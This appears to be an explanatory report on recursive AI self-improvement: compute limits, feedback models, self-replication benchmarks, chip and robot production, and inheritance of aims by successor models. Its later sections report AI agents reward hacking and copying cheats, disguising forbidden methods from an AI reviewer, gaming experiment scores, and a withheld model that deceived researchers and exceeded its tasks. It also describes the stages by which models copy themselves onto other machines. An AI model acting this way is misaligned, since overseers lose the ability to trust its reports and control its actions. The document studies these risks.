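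With fixed compute, Greenblatt's rule of thumb amounts to a λ of 0.55. If β is still 0.5, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes almost nine months. Progress would keep accelerating, but slowly enough for people to anticipate it.

The rule may also overstate how well research effort can replace compute. It assumes there is no limit, but researchers might run out of useful things to do while they waited for results. Compute would then set a ceiling, much like the 20 days in the Amdahl's law example. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Much of the uncertainty is about whether experiments have to get bigger as models do.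 If small trials are enough, clever researchers can get by with little compute.

The other main use of compute is training the models themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Sam McCandlish said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

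That is evidence that better models do not always require much larger training runs. The disclosed figure covers only the training of the models, not the experiments that led to them, so it does not show that developers can do without experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithmic progress looks less dramatic over the previous decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware multiplied the compute a dollar could buy by about 1.5, spending grew 2.5-fold, and algorithms became three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about elevenfold a year. If the amount of compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to maintain that pace.

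Some algorithms also work much better at a large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in very small training runs and 28 times as efficient in runs a hundred times larger. At the scale of the first Transformers, in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 91-fold. Part of what looks like progress in ideas therefore came from growth in compute. But researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large runs because they expected more compute. If compute had been fixed, they might have found different ones.

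Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as in 2025. The old algorithms would have needed about ten times the 2025 compute to match it, so the company concludes that its algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient. To measure the gain at fixed compute, it should train with the new algorithms on the 2025 amount of compute, and it might then find a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, when compute has barely grown in between. Kaplan's disclosure gives Davidson's argument some support, because compute grew less than outsiders thought and so can explain less of the progress.

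Compute will probably keep growing, because better AI earns money that developers can spend on chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. This economic feedback is slower than the feedback through software, but it could restart progress that had stalled because developers could not run enough experiments.

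### How long each round takes

The doubling times in the table's second column shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real developer has to design, train and test each model before it can help with the next.

Ord calls the time needed for one round of self-improvement the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. Self-improvement also happens in steps, but some take months or years.

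Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, halving each time, all fit into two years, but the total has no limit if they take one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. Ord thinks rounds will very probably stop getting shorter at some point, because training and testing always take some time. A minimum round length would rule out infinite capability in a finite time, but growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a proportionally larger gain than the last, and progress could still be too fast for people to follow.

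Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also allows for this delay, but measures the strength of the feedback separately, with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and other bottlenecks, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, half of that gain survives, and research becomes 4% harder. R is then 5/4, or 1.25, and the effects of the improvement grow from one round to the next. If R is below 1, they fade. In Jones's model with no losses to bottlenecks, R is λ/β, which is 0.8 in the first column of the table and 2 in the second.

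Extra money or compute can speed up research without changing R. The delay doesn't change R either, but at high speeds it limits growth, because an effect can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. R can also fall back below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder, which would end the acceleration unless someone found a new approach.

Burtsev adds that two developers could sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone, a possibility that studies of a single company miss. Suppose each has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's through publications, shared tools or hiring. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements would grow as they passed back and forth. A company that measured only its own feedback could wrongly conclude that no explosion was under way.

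These models share the same main condition. Cunningham and colleagues and Burtsev independently arrived at nearly the same threshold, and Ord's equations also contain it. The models differ mostly in emphasis. The economists focus on the strength of the feedback and what might block it, while Ord and Burtsev show that the delay matters too. None of the models establishes which side of the threshold AI development will end up on.

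### Fast progress from other causes

A steep rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Burtsev shows that a developer with plenty of compute and staff can advance quickly even while R is below 1, and that the effect may be too small to notice when R first passes 1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This new method could have sped up progress even if AI had given researchers no help.

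A more recent acceleration is harder to explain. In November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that makes it reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured it on a single dataset taken from its own code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text. It is also unclear from the loss alone how much of the faster fall came from AI's help and how much from larger training runs or better data.

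Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the same caution to METR's estimate. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. AI would still have prompted the extra compute, but the pace of progress would depend on Anthropic's ability to keep buying it. Such progress is much easier to interrupt than a process that needs only software.

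### An agent that rewrote its own code

In September 2026 the company Weco AI tested self-improvement directly, on a small scale. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves the code around a model. This code controls how an agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

One agent reads earlier versions of a research agent, along with their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one. The new version then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, so it cannot do better just by spending more. The system keeps the new version only if its solutions score higher on data it never saw.

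In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. On a separate set of tasks, it cheated in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting version.

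These gains are real and useful, but the experiment did not show that they speed up the next round. The underlying models stayed the same throughout, and the agent built by Weco's engineers proposed the rewrites, rather than the improved agents. When the researchers did give one of the improved agents that job, it found further improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better than the engineers' agent, and more runs were too expensive.

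The system found the first two improvements within six attempts and needed another 79 to find the other five. One would expect this slowdown if ideas get harder to find, though seven improvements are too few to estimate β.

### What data would decide it

According to METR's note, the most uncertain part of the calculation is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. Outsiders can do little more than guess, because only the companies have the necessary figures. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to publish the training compute of their recent models and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how small that share was at first, so they can't tell how much research effort the increase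 added.

An experiment could show whether compute is the bottleneck. A developer would randomly give some teams more research labour and others more compute, then compare their progress. If teams with twice the labour and the same compute progressed almost twice as fast, a software explosion would be more plausible. If they hardly sped up, compute would be the bottleneck. The economists admit this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. A company could more cheaply ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although productivity surveys have been unreliable before.

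Davidson's test is simpler because developers only need to train with their newest algorithms on last year's amount of compute. Repeating it for several generations would show whether new algorithms still bring large gains when compute doesn't increase.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates compute. Data on AI's share of the research and on compute would help fill gaps in the economists' data. But AI could do nearly all of the work and still add too little to sustain an acceleration, so developers would also need to report how much more research they get done each time they adopt a better model. On the economists' figures, a gain in research of more than about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be the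 warning sign.

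## Whether AI could copy itself and build its own chips and robots

Most estimates of an intelligence explosion in software assume that the number of chips stays roughly fixed. An AI system could get around this limit by copying itself onto existing computers or by making new ones. AI systems are close to being able to copy themselves. In simplified tests in 2026, some models did so from start to finish without human help. They are much further from being able to make new computers. AI now helps to design chips, and robot arms help to make robots, but people still run the factories and no factory makes all its own parts.

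### Copying in software

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built *RepliBench* to measure how well AI agents can copy themselves. Its 86 tasks cover four abilities: getting resources such as money and computers, obtaining the model's files, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The first five models tested posed no credible threat of copying themselves, although they succeeded at many parts of the process.

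Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought the models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

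In *SOCK* (2025), an academic benchmark of self-copying, eight AI models succeeded in 65% of the combinations of model and task. But the benchmark counts copying a file on the same computer as a basic form of self-copying, and setting up a working copy on a second machine is much harder and more dangerous.

A model may also pass each stage often but rarely complete all of them. If it had a 60% chance of getting through each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If its chance at each stage rose to 90%, it would complete all four about 66% of the time. Moderate progress at each stage can therefore produce a sudden jump in how often the model completes all four.

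In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of the whole sequence on poorly secured, internet-connected household devices. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could do many of the steps but struggled to complete them all. When Anthropic removed some of the security steps, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Anthropic projected that small models would be able to copy themselves autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate.

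Anthropic expected such copies to spread slowly, but warned that they would be hard to shut down because they would have no central off switch. Their number would grow only if each copy made, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone removed it. None of the tests measures that directly. In February, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when they might, as Computer Weekly reported. Anthropic's later result makes one part of such a scenario more plausible, but a program that can spread is still far from being impossible to contain.

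### Why copying is easier than improving

Copying a model takes no research, while improving one depends on research judgment, where AI is still weakest. Copying also takes far less time and computing power than a training run, and success is easy to check by seeing whether the copy runs.

An escaped copy would also have the files it needs to run, but not its developer's training data, training code or cluster of chips, which it would need to build a successor. Poorly secured household devices couldn't adequately replace the cluster because they can run only small models, which are the least useful for AI research.

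Limited computing power was also the main reason the small model that an AI system trained for Conitzer was so weak. Conitzer suggests that a few important algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI system to train a model more powerful than itself. Finding those improvements would take research, however, and an AI system could not get the chips it needs by copying itself.

### What a self-reproducing machine must contain

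In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine like itself. It could follow a description of itself, but a complete description would have to include the description, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

1. A constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
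2. A copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, gives the new machine its own copy of the description and starts it.
4. A description of the first three parts.

The description doesn't need to include a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked this out before biologists knew the structure of DNA. He also saw that a machine could have descendants more complex than itself, because if someone added a new component to the description, the offspring would have that component and pass it on.

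This account helps explain why software is so easy to copy. A model's files are its description, and any suitable computer that people have already built can serve as the constructor. A self-reproducing robot would need its own constructor, including everything required to make motors and chips. Von Neumann's detailed design avoided this difficulty because it existed only on an imaginary grid of cells, where it didn't have to obtain materials.

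### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara tried to design a real self-replicating system. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the group's proceedings as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated lunar factory that people on Earth could reprogram. It would make various products, including copies of itself that could also copy themselves.

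Freitas (1981) describes a version of the design that would start from a 100-ton "seed" and grow into a full factory. How well the plan worked would depend on "closure", meaning how much of what it needed the factory could make for itself. The factory would have to make every kind of part, and enough of each. To prove that it could, the engineers would have had to list every part, down to each screw, spring and washer. They argued that closure was plausible but did not compile that list.

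The group recommended that NASA start immediately on a small laboratory demonstration and have a factory running on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. No such factory exists, but the study shows that engineers took the idea seriously long before modern AI and had already identified the supply of parts as a central problem.

### Chips that AI helps to design

AI has made more progress in designing chips than in making them. Designers choose a chip's overall structure, work out the circuits, check that they behave correctly and arrange them on the silicon. A computer can test much of this before anyone makes the chip, so the work suits AI for the same reason programming does. Genewein and colleagues list improvements to the circuits of production chips among AI's results so far.

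Companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate chip design. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour, and about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble hiring engineers who know the most advanced tools. The article says that AI is helping cut design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to finish designing Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, but the article does not separate the time AI saved from what Broadcom's experienced engineers contributed. It also notes that most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them, which leaves AI developers short of good training examples.

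Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, now also offer AI agents. In *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Downing (2026) reports that Synopsys presented seven specialised agents in September and planned a general release by the end of 2026. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) writes that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that older design tools still check the work of all the agents.

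In November, a start-up made the boldest claim, that its AI agents had designed an entirely new processor architecture, called Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per unit of energy as a simple processor core that executes instructions in order. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, the advantage fell to 3.83 times. The results are good evidence that AI can explore unfamiliar designs, but they come from tests done before manufacture, and only a finished chip could show whether this design works as well as predicted.

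### From a design to a chip

Turning a finished design into a chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars, very pure materials and specialised machines from several countries. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. An AI system would need control of such a factory to make its own chips without people. To expand production without people, it would also have to make the printing machines, their mirrors and lasers, and the tools used to make them.

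Manufacturing time also limits companies such as Ricursive Intelligence, which want AI to design the chips it runs on. Even if AI could design a chip in a day, a factory would take months to make it, and someone would have to install it in a data centre.

### Robots in robot factories

Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robot arms already help make other robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 arms in 2025, but only about 16,000 humanoid robots. Most of the humanoids went to research or marketing because they could do little useful work.

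People still do much of the work in robot factories. One of the best-known, Agility's RoboFab, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, and Agility plans to employ 500 people there and make 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Because that workforce is small for so many robots, a shortage of assembly workers would be unlikely to hold production back for long. Replacing those workers with robots would not remove the other limits on production.

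Research robots come closer to reproducing themselves, but only when someone supplies sophisticated parts. In 2005, a team at Cornell University built a robot out of four identical cubes, each containing a motor and electronics. It could assemble a copy of itself within minutes if people placed fresh cubes within its reach. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University demonstrated robots made of magnetic bars that could grow by attaching more bars, including one that served as a kind of walking stick. Both teams showed that robots can do the final assembly, but none of these robots could make the cubes or bars.

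### The last missing parts

Suppose a robot factory makes 90% of each robot's mass and imports the rest. If each year's imports weigh as much as 1,000 whole robots, they supply the missing tenth of 10,000 robots. The factory cannot make more than that, however many robots work in it. In general:

N = M / (1 − c)

N is the most robots the factory can make in a year, M is the mass of the imports divided by the mass of one complete robot, and c is the share of each robot's mass that the factory makes itself.

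Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 robots, and each can build one more per year as long as there are enough parts. The table shows how the total grows if imports stay the same.

| Share of mass made inside | Most robots per year | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 26,000 | 76,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 32,000 | 428,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,024,000 |
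| 100% | No limit from imports | 32,000 | 1,024,000 |

At 90%, the number of robots doubles each year for four years and then grows by a steady 10,000 a year. At 99.9%, the number is still doubling after ten years, though the doubling will also stop soon afterwards. Growth can stay exponential indefinitely only if the factory makes everything itself or its suppliers grow as fast as it does.

Mass can also be a misleading measure. A robot's chips weigh very little, but a factory that makes every other part still can't finish a robot without them.

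The bottleneck for humanoid robots is currently the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one type of precision reducer, and that the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output.

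That limit can rise, since reducers do not require the extreme precision of chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. A missing part is therefore likely to delay growth for a few years if ordinary factories can make it, but could do so for much longer if only one company in the world can.

### What machines still cannot do

For an AI system to reproduce itself and its hardware without people, it would need several abilities that no system has yet shown together:

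- copying itself past real security and keeping the copies running
- taking a new chip from first idea to reliable manufactured product
- making advanced chips and the machines that produce them
- controlling robots well enough to do most manual work in unfamiliar places
- building factories and power plants, and repairing them when they break
- mining and refining materials, and turning them into every part the system needs

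AI might gain some of these abilities quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because those jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, which suggests to him that robots have mainly lacked a good enough controller. The argument is strong for factory arms and simple grippers but less convincing for the whole list of abilities, since even a skilled controller needs a factory to operate.

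### How fast an automated industry could double

Binder also estimates how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and how much equipment each one needs. To these he applies a method that von Neumann devised for a different purpose from his self-reproducing machine. It finds the mix of industries that lets the output of every good grow at the same rate, and makes that rate as high as possible. The good whose output is hardest to expand limits how fast the others can grow.

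Physical output now doubles every few decades. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be of little use without more workers. An economy that could manufacture its workers could put far more of its output into growth.

| Binder's case | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation with nearly all output reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
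| Half of output reinvested | About 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Electricity, starting from today's economy | About four years, then two more |

The last row is the best guide to the early years. Today's economy has few capable robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work. He does not think current AI is close to being able to do that, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

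For comparison, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, according to Denain and Rivière. That was a single product, and the government redirected much of the economy to make it. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would still replace only a small share of them. The estimate assumes that people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots building robots, which would speed up later waves of production.

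Binder considers the possibility that machines can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This is the same calculation as for missing parts, with labour in place of imports. It holds only if those workers can learn the remaining task. Most of them couldn't learn to make the optics for a chip-printing machine, at least not soon.

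His tables have a similar weakness, because they average over whole industries and can hide a single machine or material that nobody can replace. A one-year doubling time is therefore more plausible for an economy that already makes everything it needs than for one still working toward that. But Binder assumes no new technology, and AI able to run such an economy would probably invent some.

Even a doubling time of two years would change the balance of power between countries. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rivals' output and capacity to make weapons. Governments that expected this would have a strong reason to start early, whether or not they thought it was safe.

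## Whether successors would keep the aims people gave them

A copy of a model has the same aims as the original because it has the same files. A successor goes through training again, and nothing guarantees that it will have the aims its developers wanted. Even a rare failure becomes likely over many generations. Much of the case against letting AI build its successors depends on how often such failures would happen and how often people would notice them. Experiments show that models can pass on traits in ways that are hard to see, but also that AI agents can reduce many of the faults people know how to measure.

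### How a fault gets into the next model

Training data is the most direct way for a model to pass its tendencies on to a successor. Developers already train new models partly on material that older models wrote. If an older model tends to overstate its results, that material will contain overstatements, and the new model will learn to imitate them.

A successor can inherit a fault through grading even when its training data is clean. When an older model scores a new one's attempts, training strengthens whatever earns high scores. If the grader scores confident answers as though they were accurate, the successor will sound surer than it should. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that all agents trained with the same grader inherit its biases.

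An older model may also write the successor's training code and design its tests. A bug in the code can change what the successor learns, and a badly designed test can fail to detect the change. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model taking it that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. If agents also decide how to measure alignment, a flaw in their measure will affect all the later research that relies on it.

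Finally, a model could influence its successor on purpose, for example by slipping examples into the training data. The closest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which monitored AI agents as they trained other models. In eight of 1,601 attempts, an agent disguised a forbidden method to try to get it past the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. The agents were trying to raise their scores, not to choose a successor's aims, but a model that was trying to do so could use the same trick.

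### Twenty generations

A simple formula shows how the risk builds up:

P = (1 − f × (1 − c))ⁿ

P is the probability that the original aims survive n generations, f is the chance that any one generation loses them, and c is the share of those losses that developers catch and repair.

Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of losing the aims people gave the first. Without checks, the chance that twenty generations in a row keep those aims is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If checks catch nine failures in ten, only one generation in 200 goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Nobody has measured the failure rate or the catch rate for real models, so these figures are only illustrative.

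The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption, with a 5% chance of failure per generation | Chance that the aims survive 20 generations |
|---|---|
| No checks | 0.36 |
| Checks catch nine failures in ten | 0.90 |
| Two independent checks, each of which catches nine in ten | 0.99 |
| Two such checks that miss the same failures | 0.90 |
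| Checks catch nine in ten for ten generations, then none | 0.57 |
| No checks, but one shared cause makes either every generation fail or none | 0.95 |

As the last row shows, dependence between generations can help. If the 5% is the chance that a training method doesn't work at all, a method that works once will keep working. But dependence between checks is harmful, because a second check adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first. Bowkis and colleagues expect many shared blind spots, since agents often have the same training data and even the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and human reviewers share biases too.

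They give the example of ten research papers that all conclude the next model is not scheming. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten will be wrong only one time in ten billion. But if the papers rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being false, all ten will fail one time in ten.

Checks may also get worse as models become more capable and their work becomes harder to follow. If a faulty model passes them, it may help to check the next one.

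### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with several animals. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then train a "student", usually a copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says cats more often than it did before the training.

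The usual explanation is that teacher and student start with nearly the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher on one kind of output moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can also change its other behaviour. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies this in small models that recognise handwritten digits, and warns that a student could inherit misalignment from entirely safe data.

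Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% when the prompt began with the same standard message as in training, but only to 12.9% without the message. These results are reassuring about how far such traits spread, but a tester who left out the message would have missed most of the change.

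Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after retraining all the weights of a much smaller model. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. When both were the same, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points and a largest gain of 61.

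In another version, closer to grading, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given each next word. The student still picked up the teacher's preference. Removing animal names from the words the student learned from greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it when the two models were the same.

A preference for a particular animal is harmless, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a teacher model can also pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looks harmless. The teacher determined which way the student model's behaviour changed, and the data determined how much. If this is right, an aligned teacher might pass on good behaviour in the same way.

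These results suggest that a successor made by training an existing model further is more exposed than one trained from scratch, because it starts out closer to its teacher. In both cases, developers need to know which model wrote the training data and whether they trust that model, because removing visibly bad examples is not enough.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

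Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling agents that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

Catching the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code in the record cheated, since they could still learn from it how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Among agents who were warned, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labelled as accepted.

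In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A developer with thousands of agents therefore can't treat their errors as independent.

The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, ran most of them on one OpenAI model, and tested only programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

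The habit also faded when agents started afresh. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen no cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The danger for successors is that accepted cheats could end up in their training data. Vaid says it is still an open question whether that would cause lasting misalignment.

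### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September.

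The case shows that a more capable version can fall short on alignment even when the company has just released its predecessor, and that alignment tests can lead a company to give up a product. It is not evidence that an earlier model passed on the fault, and it cannot show how many faults the tests missed.

A company that cancels a model's release can still use that model to build the next one. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra and similar models it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. For self-improvement, the decision about internal use matters more than the one about public release.

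### Agents that reduce known faults

The more hopeful evidence comes from using agents for alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, in which a strong model trained on labels from a weak one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The aim was for the strong model to perform as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Agents closed 97% of the gap to that level of performance, while two people closed 23%.

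The two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their results on a forum. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe some of the methods the agents invented in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. One method closed 75% of the gap by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped them.

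The agents had worked with chat data. On new data, their best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The company tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the weak result may be due more to the limits of the trial than to the agents.

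Some agents also gamed the experiment by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels, or by ignoring the weak model and choosing the most common answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the episode shows how hard it is to design a score that agents cannot exploit.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found training methods that reduced all ten in small open models. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They worked better than the ideas of 28 human researchers, though each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results.

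In a test closer to a model aligning its successor, the researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

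This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent had also used the same kind of audit to choose its best solution, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Across the main experiments, agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from those attempts.

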